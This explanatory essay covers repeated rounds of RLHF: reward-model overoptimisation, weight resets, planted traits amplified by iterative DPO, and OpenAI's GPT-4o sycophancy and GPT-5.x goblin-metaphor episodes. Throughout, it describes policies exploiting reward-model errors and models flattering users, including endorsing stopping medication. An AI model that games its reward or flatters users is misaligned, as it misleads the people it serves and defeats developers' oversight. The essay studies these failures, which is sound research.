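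Further rounds are also not guaranteed to settle on a stable reward model. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if it would stay the same after the developer trained a policy on it, collected new comparisons and refitted it. Existing proofs of rapid convergence to such a model assume, among other conditions, that a small change in the reward model causes only a limited change in the policy's responses. PPO generally breaks that condition, since a slight change in reward can lead to a very different policy.

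### Keeping the old comparisons

Wolf and colleagues trained the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far, on only the latest comparisons, or on a sample from all rounds no larger than one round's data. Training on all the data gave the highest gold scores, especially at KL values between 50 and 200. Sampling did slightly better than using only the latest data. Ensuring that each instruction appeared exactly once in the sample made little difference.

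The sampled version, with the weights reset, is the most informative about repetition, because early and late rounds differ mainly in where their data came from. The fourth policy did much better than the first, so the source of the comparisons must have mattered. Anthropic's test with equal amounts of data had a similar result, but its later batches may have had better human labelling, whereas here the same gold model labelled every round.

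The further advantage of keeping all the data probably comes largely from its volume. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance, and that four passes over the same data were no better than one. If a similar threshold applied to Wolf and colleagues' models, and each instruction supplied one comparison, the first reward model had too little data and the combined data reached the threshold in round two. The first-round collapse might then have been much milder with 4,000 comparisons from the start. The experiment didn't include a single round of that size, so it can't show how much a developer gains by spreading the same number of labels over four rounds.

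Keeping old comparisons may also stop a policy from rediscovering an exploit. Suppose the first policy learns to pad its answers with lists. The next reward model marks lists down, so the second policy learns to flatter the user instead. A third reward model trained only on the latest comparisons would get many examples of flattery but few of lists. The third policy starts again from the SFT model, so it could easily go back to lists. Training the reward model on all the comparisons gives it evidence against both exploits.

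Some of the benefit of a new round may be available without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a way to refit the reward model during training, giving more weight to old comparisons of responses that the current policy is likely to produce. The policy reached a higher final reward than with ordinary PPO, which stagnated early. But reweighting can't add information about types of responses that no one has compared, where a policy is most likely to find errors in the reward model.

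### Combining reward models

Instead of retraining on a growing dataset, a developer could keep the old reward models and combine them with the latest one. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights into one model. With reward models of 70 million parameters, none of these methods clearly beat using the latest model alone, and none matched training on all the data. Averaging scores also means running every model during policy training, which takes more time and memory.

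The larger reward models, with 160 million parameters, did better throughout, and the improvement was greatest for the methods that average several models' scores or take the lowest. By the fourth round, both methods approached the result of keeping all the data, so combining reward models may be a reasonable substitute when the individual models are good enough. However, the experiment covered only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards.

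### Resetting the weights worked best

The researchers also varied the weights from which the policy started each round.

| Start of each round | Starting distance from the SFT model | Gold score over four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model (reset) | Zero | Improved each round, with the best results overall |
| Between the previous round's start and end (interpolated) | Large | Improved steadily on average, but badly damaged runs did not recover |
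| End of the previous round (continued) | Large | Fell again in round 2, with an average no higher than zero in rounds 3 and 4 |

The continued policies had better reward models in later rounds. A counterpart that used the same sampled data but reset the weights improved every time. So fresh comparisons repaired the reward model, but that was not enough to fix a policy that had already gone wrong.

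Wolf and colleagues blame falling entropy, which left the policy with little variety to learn from. The gradient calculation described earlier shows why this would slow recovery. Suppose a damaged policy gives a good answer 0.1% of the time and a bad one otherwise, and the new reward model correctly scores the good answer one point higher. A gradient step then raises the good answer's internal score in proportion to about 0.001. With the same correct reward, the figure is 0.25, or about 250 times larger, for an SFT model that gives each answer half the time.

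Interpolation helps because it moves the policy back towards earlier weights that produced better answers. But some seeds were too overoptimised for interpolation to fix, which the average doesn't show. This matters in practice because a developer with one expensive training run has only one seed. Wolf and colleagues suspect that interpolated policies might match or overtake reset ones after more rounds, since a reset policy has to make all its progress within a single round. The interpolated policies did benefit substantially from the larger reward model, but four rounds were too few to test the idea.

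Starting each round from the previous round's weights can also carry over habits that don't come from errors in the reward. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), covered in the next section, tests whether such a habit grows over the rounds.

### Weights, reference and length of training

The continued and reset policies differed in how long they were trained as well as in their starting weights. By the end of round 4, a continued policy had been through 24,000 steps of PPO and a reset policy only 6,000, so some of the damage to the continued policies may come from too much training. A continued run with 1,500 steps per round would have matched the reset policy's total.

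A prediction by Gao and colleagues gives a reason to think that shorter rounds would have gone better. They measure distance as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and find that, in one long round of reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks and then falls. Now split the same distance into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes $R(d/k)$, and the total is

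$$k\,R(d/k) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k).$$

The extra term, $b\,d \log k$, is the benefit of repetition. Under this formula, four rounds would let the policy move four times as far before the gold score peaked, and the gain at the peak would be four times as large. Gao and colleagues caution that this can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, and the fading gains that Wolf and colleagues found are consistent with such a limit.

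The formula describes a policy that continues from round to round, the version that did worst in the experiment. But to reach the highest total, each round must stop at its own peak. Wolf and colleagues' first round ran well past its peak, so the next one started from a damaged policy. They too stress early stopping for developers who don't reset the weights. This is difficult in practice because a developer without a gold model can't see the peak directly.

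The interpolated runs updated the reference policy each round, which could also have contributed, since nothing held the policy close to the SFT model over all four rounds.

Other experiments suggest that a new reference is not harmful in itself. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) kept the current weights and periodically made them the new reference. This improved results on a summarisation task, and the reward model was more accurate on the resulting policy's responses. They attribute this to flatter regions, where small changes to the policy have little effect on its reward. In a training run described in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), performance on programming-contest problems dropped sharply. Resetting the reference and the optimiser's stored state restored stability.

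Both works call replacing the reference a reset, but it has nearly the opposite effect of a weight reset. Returning the weights to the SFT model undoes the policy's movement, while replacing the reference keeps that movement and lets the policy go further. Neither experiment collected new preferences between resets, so they don't show which kind works better in repeated rounds.

### When fresh comparisons fail to repair the reward

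Wolf and colleagues' reward models improved with every round, but new data does not always help. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a cycle in which the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, and by the time retraining corrects that error, the policy is exploiting a new one.

They demonstrated this in a simulation without language. The policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, where true quality had a single sharp peak. A small neural network learned to predict quality from the 50 most recent samples. Each of the 4,000 iterations added five new samples. The policy first moved towards the peak, then drifted away from it.

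A larger network largely prevented the drift. Keeping the latest 500 samples did not reliably prevent it, but keeping all of them, 20,000 by the end, let the policy approach the peak. These results agree with Wolf and colleagues that old data and larger reward models both help, and suggest that keeping only a modest number of recent comparisons may not be enough.

Gauthier and colleagues also propose a change to the policy's reward. If $r$ is a response's current score and $U$ its true quality, one small training step on that response changes its score by roughly

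$$-\eta\,(r - U)\,\lVert \nabla r \rVert^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla r$ measures how the score depends on the reward model's weights. Retraining lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones. Ordinary RLHF ignores this, so they add a multiple of the expected change to the score in advance. In a made-up case, one response scores 8 but is worth 4, and another scores 7 and is worth 7. If the adjustment is half the error, their new scores are 6 and 7, and the policy learns from the better one. True quality is unknown in practice, so a second version estimates the error from how scores changed in the reward model's last update.

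They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B with 500 prompts, using a frozen copy of the same model in place of people. On a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, another model compared the answers. Excluding ties, it chose those from the adjusted training over those from ordinary repeated RLHF in 63% of comparisons. The version of the method that does not use true quality won 55%.

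That is weak evidence that collapse happens in language models. The comparison doesn't include the model before training, so ordinary RLHF may also have improved it, but by a smaller amount. The stand-in for human judges picked whichever text was more predictable to the original Llama model, which is a poor imitation of human taste. The training used a single random seed and ran on a laptop.

### Larger models and missing measurements

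Ramé, Ferret and colleagues ran the closest large-scale test of interpolation in *WARP* (2024), before Wolf and colleagues' study. They trained Google's Gemma 7B for five iterations. In each, they trained two policies separately, merged their weights, and started the next iteration 30% of the way from the old starting point to the merged model. Rewards at a given KL improved every time, but by less in later iterations.

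In side-by-side comparisons with an outside model, Mistral 7B v2, the policy's score rose from 0.23 after the first iteration to 0.26 after the third, then fell to 0.24 by the fifth. The later iterations ran for 5,000 steps, compared with 9,000 for the first, which may explain part of the slowdown. Interpolation can evidently work on a policy about 17 times the size of Wolf and colleagues'. But the reward model stayed the same throughout, so the policy was optimised repeatedly without new preferences.

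*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) did update both the policy and the reward model, using comparisons between responses from the new policy and the previous one. Both were still improving in the second round, but the experiment ran for only two rounds, so it didn't test whether gains fade after the third. None of these larger tests compares reset, interpolated and continued weights while collecting fresh preferences.

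The result of such a test is hard to predict. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimised by almost the same amount against the same reward model, so a larger policy might not be more fragile. They also found that larger reward models were more robust. If both findings carry over, a first round at a big laboratory would do less damage than it did here, and continuing training from that round's weights would be less risky. However, two policy sizes are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the models were from the GPT-3 family.

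A gold reward model is also an unusually easy judge to learn from. It scores responses by a single fixed standard, whereas people disagree and sometimes choose a response that only looks better. Gao and colleagues add that reward models may make similar errors, which would make it easier for a small one to imitate a large one than to imitate people. Rounds judged by people could therefore close the gap more slowly than the simulated ones did.

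Wolf and colleagues did not directly measure response diversity. Their account of falling entropy suggests that continued policies became narrower, but a reset policy could have ended up narrow too. Resetting restores the SFT model's variety only at the start of a round, and 6,000 steps of PPO then move the policy far from the SFT model again. A fourth-round policy that gave the same good answer to an instruction every time would still have earned an excellent gold score. Sampling several responses to each of the 2,000 test instructions after every round would have shown whether reset policies also became narrow.

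## Whether a planted trait grows from round to round

Repeated rounds might strengthen a trait even when the reward model has no errors to exploit. For example, if a model's answers are slightly flattering and the next version learns from them, that version could flatter more.

In one theory, such growth is hard to avoid. Ren, Guo and colleagues, in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, describe a chain of learners who all start with the same prior beliefs. Each learner studies examples from the one before, chooses the most probable explanation of them, and writes new examples based on it. They prove that after enough generations, the learners converge on an explanation favoured by the shared prior, unless a filtering step rules it out. The proof requires each learner to choose the single most probable explanation. If learners instead picked one at random, in proportion to its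 probability, they would eventually reproduce the prior without sharpening it.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, by Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, reports a direct test using traits that the researchers planted. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, like rounding a number to the nearest ten. The researchers found that training a model to imitate its predecessor's outputs usually left a trait unchanged or weakened it, but that training on preferences was an exception.

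### Seven traits and a threshold

The researchers planted each trait by training a model on a small set of extreme examples written by another model. The seven traits were superstitious optimism, mystical bliss, misanthropy, sycophancy, hopelessness, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, which the examples expressed as reckless financial advice. In one example of superstitious optimism, someone complains of not having enough time, and the answer recommends the one task "that glows" and promises that a golden thread will guide them.

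After each cycle of training, the model answered 12 questions per trait. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each answer from 1 to 100 on how strongly it showed the trait and on how coherent it was. The researchers averaged the scores GPT-4o-mini might have given, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if it gave 75 a probability of 0.4, 80 a probability of 0.3 and 70 a probability of 0.2, the score would be the weighted sum, 68, divided by the total probability, 0.9, or about 75.6.

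With $s(M_j)$ as the trait score after cycle $j$, a run counted as growth if

$$\max_{j \ge 4}\,\big[s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})\big] \ge 15.$$

A trait counted as growing if its score was at least 15 points above the seeded model's at any cycle from the fourth onward. Roe and colleagues chose 15 points to exceed the noise in the judge's scores. Under this rule, a brief spike counts as growth but a steady rise of 14 points does not, and a trait can't qualify if the seeded model already scores above 85.

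Twelve questions and a small judge model can probably show which way a trait is moving, but they measure its level only roughly. The questions also fit some traits better than others. The misalignment questions are about things like energy drinks, parking and a lost wallet, so a model could give terrible investment advice and still score low on misalignment. For the Nvidia trait, the judge also gave credit for general caution, because the researchers thought pessimism about one company's shares was too narrow to survive many cycles.

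### Imitation rarely made a trait grow

In the first loop, the seeded model answered open-ended requests for advice, and the researchers used SFT to train a fresh copy of the initial model on the answers. That copy generated the training data for the next fresh copy, so only data carried over from round to round.

Planted traits grew only in isolated settings, and small changes to the setup could stop the growth. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger samples made the trait steadier. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

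This growth looks largely like chance. A sample of 30 answers can easily contain too much or too little of a trait, and the next model copies the error. Replications support this explanation for most traits. When Roe and colleagues reran settings that had produced growth, keeping the same seeded model but changing the random seeds, growth recurred in 43 of 170 runs, 36 of them for hopelessness. When they also retrained the seeded model, growth recurred in 1 of 170 runs. The second figure overstates how fragile the growth is, because the trait often failed to take hold in the retrained seeded model. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples could raise the seeded model's score from about 5 to 40, and two more examples took it past 80.

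A second loop used free-form documents to imitate how AI-written text gets into later models' training data. The planted trait grew in 12 of 270 trials, five each for bliss and the Nvidia trait and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, each new model learned from only 30 documents, and with 50 the trait held steady or decayed.

These results conflict less with the theory of Ren and colleagues than they seem to. Every copy started from the same initial model, so the theory predicts that whatever that model already favoured will grow. A planted trait did not come from that model, so it should tend to fade.

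### A loop that always prefers the newest model

The preference loop used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. It ran as follows:

1. Plant the trait with DPO on 100 prompts, with the seed example as the preferred answer and the initial model's answer as the rejected one.
2. Sample answers to between 40 and 160 prompts from both the latest model and the initial model.
3. Label every answer from the latest model as preferred and every answer from the initial model as rejected.
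4. Train the latest model on these pairs with DPO, using the model at the start of the cycle as the reference policy.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new model.

No person or reward model compares the answers. The design imitates a developer who keeps updating a model while its users keep preferring the newest version.

If the latest model mentions luck slightly more often than the initial one, luck is more common among the preferred answers, and DPO makes it more common still. The next round compares an even more superstitious model with the same initial model, so the two sets of answers differ more. The labels, taken together, never favour less of the trait.

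The exact solution shows how strong this pressure could be. Let $\pi_0$ be the initial model and $\pi_{j-1}$ the latest one. The reward that best fits the labels is $\log(\pi_{j-1}/\pi_0)$, which is high for any answer that the latest model gives more readily than the initial model. Substituting it into the solution for one round gives

$$\pi_j \;\propto\; \pi_{j-1}\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}}{\pi_0}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

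The log-odds gap between the two models grows by a factor of $1 + 1/\beta$ each round because the reward grows along with the gap. A constant reward would add the same amount each round.

One pass over at most 160 pairs would fall far short of that solution. Suppose each cycle adds only half the current log-odds gap between the model and the initial model. If the initial model mentions luck in 1% of its answers and the seeded model in 5%, the rate rises to 11%, 29%, 73% and 98% over the next four cycles. If each cycle instead restarts from the initial model's weights, the same amount of training lowers the rate from 5% to 2.3% and then 1.5%.

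The real runs followed this pattern, but more strongly for some traits than others. Bliss grew strongly, and in some runs it levelled off only at an extreme. In the main experiment on superstitious optimism, the trait grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle. Misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly at all. When Roe and colleagues reset the weights, superstitious optimism and misanthropy stayed close to their levels in the initial model.

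| Training | Weights reset each cycle | Weights continued |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | Usually steady or decaying, with growth in isolated settings | Much the same in the tests on hopelessness |
| Imitating documents | Growth in 12 of 270 trials | No significant growth |
| DPO against the initial model | Mostly no growth | Reliable growth for bliss and superstitious optimism |

The right-hand column shows that the trait grew reliably only when continuing the weights from one round to the next was combined with a preference for the newest model.

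The reset result is weaker evidence than the contrast with the continued models suggests. Planting the trait with DPO barely raised its score, so the early cycles scored close to the initial model and the reset runs had little of the trait to pass on. The continued models also had more training in total. A reset test with 600 pairs per cycle partly addresses this difference, because a continued model sees the same number over five cycles of 120. The trait grew in only one reset configuration, which used 600 pairs per cycle and a constant learning rate during each cycle, but its score stopped rising after the second cycle.

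That exception makes sense in the idealised model, where a reset prevents growth only if one cycle of training can't carry the model past its predecessor. At a beta of 0.1, exact training would multiply the gap tenfold per cycle even with a reset. The experiment reset both the weights and the reference policy to the initial model, so it can't separate their effects. A run that continued the weights but kept the initial model as the reference would help separate them.

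### Why preferences can overshoot their examples

SFT and DPO can push a trait in opposite directions, even with the same examples. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on answers with different numbers of bold headings. Before this training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that ranked three headings above two raised it to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading.

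Two controls show that the direction of the preference caused the jump. When the preferred response had two headings and the rejected one had three, the average fell to 1.1. When both had three, the average barely changed, at 6.1. SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in its examples, whereas DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the paired responses, far beyond the number in either.

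In the preference loop, the difference between the newest and the initial answers would have the same effect, even if both contained little of the trait. But the headings experiment used only one round, so a trait can grow out of control without repetition. A long first round on the same kind of pairs might have produced some of the growth that Roe and colleagues saw over several cycles.

### Growth at the expense of coherence

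Strong growth in a trait usually damaged the answers. In one SFT run, the superstitious model reached almost the maximum trait score but produced little except luck-related emojis. In a document run, misaligned text became short and repetitive. Roe and colleagues suggest that this trade-off is a natural safeguard, because a model with an extreme trait also becomes visibly worse.

DPO partly escaped the trade-off. The judge still found most of the answers coherent, but in the example examined, average sentence length had fallen sharply by the fourth cycle. One blissful answer to someone who fears panic includes the consolation "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." and continues in similar fragments. A developer who tracked only a coherence score could miss this change.

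Sycophancy is a more worrying exception, although it grew under SFT and only in particular settings. The answers repeated their praise but stayed fluent on the surface, and they endorsed plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. So the safeguard may be weakest for a trait that is harmful and that users may well like.

### More possible continuations, then fewer

A growing trait might seem certain to make a model less varied. To check, Roe and colleagues measured the branching factor, which Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define as

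$$\text{BF} = \exp\!\left(\frac{H}{N}\right),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a response and $N$ is its length in tokens. It can be read as the average number of plausible next tokens. A branching factor of 2 means that the model is as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In the superstitious-optimism runs with DPO and continued weights, the branching factor rose in every run where the trait grew. In three of those runs, it then fell sharply after the second or third cycle. These were also the three runs in which coherence broke down. They combined the larger datasets with the smaller betas, which let training move the model furthest. A model stuck in repetition has few plausible next tokens, so the late fall is unsurprising.

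The early rise in branching factor complicates the idea that diversity simply collapses. A mixture of superstitious and ordinary answers doesn't obviously explain the rise. If a model chose between the two styles with equal probability at the start of a 200-token answer, that choice would raise a branching factor of 2 only to about 2.007. A visible rise requires more uncertainty throughout the answer.

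A higher branching factor does not necessarily mean more ideas, because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it doesn't measure whether two different sequences of tokens have the same meaning. A model that always advises people to trust their luck, but uses new imagery each time, could have a high branching factor and almost no variety of advice. Yang and colleagues also found that unexpected text in a model's context, such as random tokens, temporarily raises the branching factor, and strange mystical phrases might do the same. Embedding distances between answers to the same question would have helped to show whether the ideas varied too.

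Yang and colleagues also provide a rare comparison of single and repeated preference training, using released models from a public pipeline to write stories. The branching factor was 4.05 before SFT, 2.35 after it, and 2.17 after either DPO or PPO. Repeated DPO lost less of the SFT model's breadth. They suggest that fresh answers and a refreshed reference exposed the model to less common responses. In the idealised model, refreshing the reference should let the narrowing accumulate, so fresh answers seem the more promising explanation. But the study covers only one pipeline and one task, and it too measures uncertainty about tokens rather than meaning.

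### Newer rejected answers and real preferences

A developer with a long-running product would probably compare recent models with each other, not with the original. Roe and colleagues therefore took the preferred answers from one model and the rejected answers from the model one cycle older, and superstitious optimism still grew reliably.

In the idealised example, this change weakens the pressure because the gap between successive models needn't keep growing. If each cycle adds half the gap in its data, the share of answers mentioning luck rises from 5% and levels off at about 22%, instead of reaching 98% within four cycles. If each cycle adds more than the gap in its data, growth would keep accelerating. Comparing recent models therefore doesn't guarantee that the trait won't grow, and the change from one version to the next may be too small for a trait score to detect.

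Both versions assume that the newer answer always wins. Real users might enjoy a little more optimism, then tire of it and start choosing less optimistic answers. The seed examples are also artificially extreme. This makes it more reassuring that SFT rarely amplified a trait, but the results are less informative about whether a subtle habit would grow under DPO, particularly in a much larger model trained on thousands of varied comparisons.

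Ren and colleagues used more realistic labels. They trained Llama-2-7B with repeated rounds of DPO on its own answers, which another language model ranked for helpfulness. Answers kept getting longer as the win rate against the SFT model rose, and became much longer than those from ordinary RLHF. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed this growth and kept most of the helpfulness, but demanding very short answers made the trained model much less helpful.

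So a judge can limit a habit without stopping the rounds, provided someone has noticed the habit and knows how much of it to discourage. Length is easy to notice, but frequent use of particular words is less obvious, and one such habit grew across several of OpenAI's released models.

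## Sycophancy and goblins in OpenAI's released models

In spring 2025, GPT-4o began to flatter ChatGPT users, and over the following winter, later models began using goblins in many of their metaphors. OpenAI published an explanation for each change. Both cases involve real users and far larger models than the experiments with planted traits, but OpenAI changed many things between versions and released few numbers.

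### Six updates to GPT-4o

GPT-4o reached ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list six updates to it over the next year.

| Date | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | A version that users tended to prefer, with no description of how its answers differed |
| 3 September 2024 | Better use of uploaded files and of memory |
| 20 November 2024 | More natural writing |
| 29 January 2025 | More recent knowledge, better maths and science, more emojis |
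| 27 March 2025 | Better instruction-following and coding, a more "intuitive" feel, fewer emojis |
| 25 April 2025 | Changes to memory, better problem-solving, a more "proactive" manner |

OpenAI withdrew the April update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. The release note gave users no reason to expect flattery. Updates may not always push a habit in the same direction, since emoji use increased in January and, according to early testers, decreased in March.

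According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company makes an update by taking a pretrained model, fine-tuning it on ideal responses that people or existing models wrote, and then running reinforcement learning with several reward signals. By this description, the previous version's weights do not carry over. A habit could still pass to the next version through the model-written responses or through users' feedback on the version they were using. OpenAI doesn't say which models wrote responses or how many they supplied. The January update also moved the training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024, so the pretrained model may have changed.

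### A new reward from users' thumbs

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights of reward signals can have a large effect in a single round. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, while users' feedback scores it 1.5 points above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer ends up half a point behind. If the two signals have equal weight, it ends up a quarter of a point ahead. With beta at 0.25 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, exact training produces the flattering answer 12% of the time under the 80% weighting and 73% under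 equal weighting. A sudden change between two versions is therefore not evidence that the effect compounded over several rounds.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about one answer at the time. Fortune quoted a comment that week that flattering answers probably win side-by-side tests, but that users hate flattery when it is everywhere. Ordinary reward models can't represent that preference, because they score each answer by itself. Someone who would enjoy a compliment in one answer out of ten might still choose the complimentary answer in every comparison. Training on those choices would push the model towards complimenting users in every answer, which nobody wanted.

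### Tests that rewarded the same thing

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company's engineers built many candidates for the April update, kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested these on a small share of users. Users preferred the responses of the winning candidate, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

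That test was itself a kind of preference training that selected among whole models instead of answers. If five candidates differ in how much they flatter, even by accident, the one users like best will tend to be a flattering one, regardless of the rewards used in training. In its August 2024 note, OpenAI also justified the update by users' preferences, so it was selecting versions this way well before it added the thumbs signal. The effect could add up over several updates if each winner influenced the next candidates.

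OpenAI's other tests of behaviour looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

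OpenAI released HH because the users who tried it had liked it. But training had just optimised for users' approval, among other things, so that approval was a poor independent check. In the simulated rounds, the gold reward model's scores could reveal overoptimisation because the policy never trained on them, but OpenAI had no equivalent check for flattery.

### The rollback went to another sycophantic version

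OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored the late-March version, known internally as GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an earlier version would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

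This is the best evidence that GPT-4o's sycophancy built up over more than one update, but it consists of impressions. OpenAI has not published scores for successive GPT-4o versions on the same sycophancy test, so the flattery might have risen a little with each update or mostly in March and April. It is also unclear whether the March and April versions were sycophantic for the same reason, because OpenAI's explanation of the thumbs signal covers only April.

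### When preference training increases agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when a round of preference training makes sycophantic answers more common. For example, if someone asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it can but aren't sure, a sycophantic answer confirms the mistake instead of correcting it.

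Let $p$ be the probability that the reference policy agrees with a user's false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing answers and $m_0$ the same average over its correcting ones. After one exact round, the probability of agreement changes by

$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement rises exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. If beta is large, so that training moves the policy only slightly, this depends only on whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. If beta is small, the exponential heavily weights the few highest-scoring answers, and Shapira and colleagues show that these answers can reverse the direction of the change.

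Their analysis covers one optimisation against a fixed reference, but the reversal also matters for repeated rounds. In the idealised model, several rounds with an updated reference equal one round at a smaller beta. Suppose correcting answers score 1 and agreeing answers score 0, except for a charming tenth of the agreeing answers, which score 3. The policy starts by agreeing half the time, and beta is 2. Agreement falls to 45% after the first round, so a sycophancy test at that point would be reassuring. With the same reward, agreement then rises to 52%, 69% and 85% over the next three rounds.

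When a model almost never agrees with a false belief, the factor $p(1-p)$ is small, so one round of training increases agreement only slightly. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident model is nearly immune. Repeated rounds could gradually remove this protection. If each round multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.7, a model that initially agrees 1% of the time would agree 2.7% of the time after one round and 59% after five.

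### Where the preference for agreement comes from

The reward gap between answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user comes from labellers' choices between the two. Shapira and colleagues prove that if those choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average gap equals the average log-odds of labellers picking the agreeing answer.

The gap can be negative even when labellers choose agreement most of the time. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with correcting answers, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1%. Labellers then choose agreement 54% of the time, but its average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of correction. Labellers who strongly penalise the worst flattery can therefore offset a mild general preference for it, at least when training is gentle.

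People may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they hold the same mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. ChatGPT users do both when, for example, they ask about a business plan they believe in and then give the reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The conjecture would explain why users' feedback worked against OpenAI's primary signal, but the paper doesn't test it, and a thumbs-up rates one answer rather than comparing two.

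The researchers used factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong answer or an unfounded challenge. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest. Some of the gap may reflect style, because the researchers used different instructions to generate the two sets and the agreeing responses may have sounded more encouraging.

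On most prompts, the reward favoured correcting the user. The researchers sampled several responses from an SFT model and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of samples increased, the chosen responses became more consistently sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and more consistently accurate on the rest. An average over all the prompts could hide much of these opposite changes. In a separate comparison over the full set, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from.

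Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. Subtracting $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of agreeing answers, whenever that amount is positive, keeps agreement at the reference policy's level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. They did not train a model with it, and it needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs. It also doesn't reduce sycophancy already present in the reference policy, so if OpenAI had applied it with GG as the reference, the next version could have been just as sycophantic as GG.

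The theory covers only part of what went wrong with GPT-4o because it defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief. The April version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, none of which requires a factual error. The same mathematics would apply to any of these behaviours if labellers or users rewarded them, but the experiments didn't measure that.

### Goblins in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4

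The second habit was harmless, so it was easier to investigate in public. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI wasn't alarmed at the time. It gives no starting rate, so both words could still have been very rare.

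GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, used the words more, and this time OpenAI found them concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned the word about 78 times as often as the average response elsewhere.

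Some of that difference came from the prompt, since any model asked for whimsy will sometimes mention goblins. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

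That percentage measures how widespread the bias was, but OpenAI doesn't say how large it was. The outputs that mentioned creatures may also have been more playful in other ways, in which case the reward favoured playfulness and only incidentally favoured goblins. A preference for either would be enough to make the word more common. In the idealised model, a small error becomes serious when it has the same sign every time, and this error usually did.

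### Spread beyond the Nerdy personality

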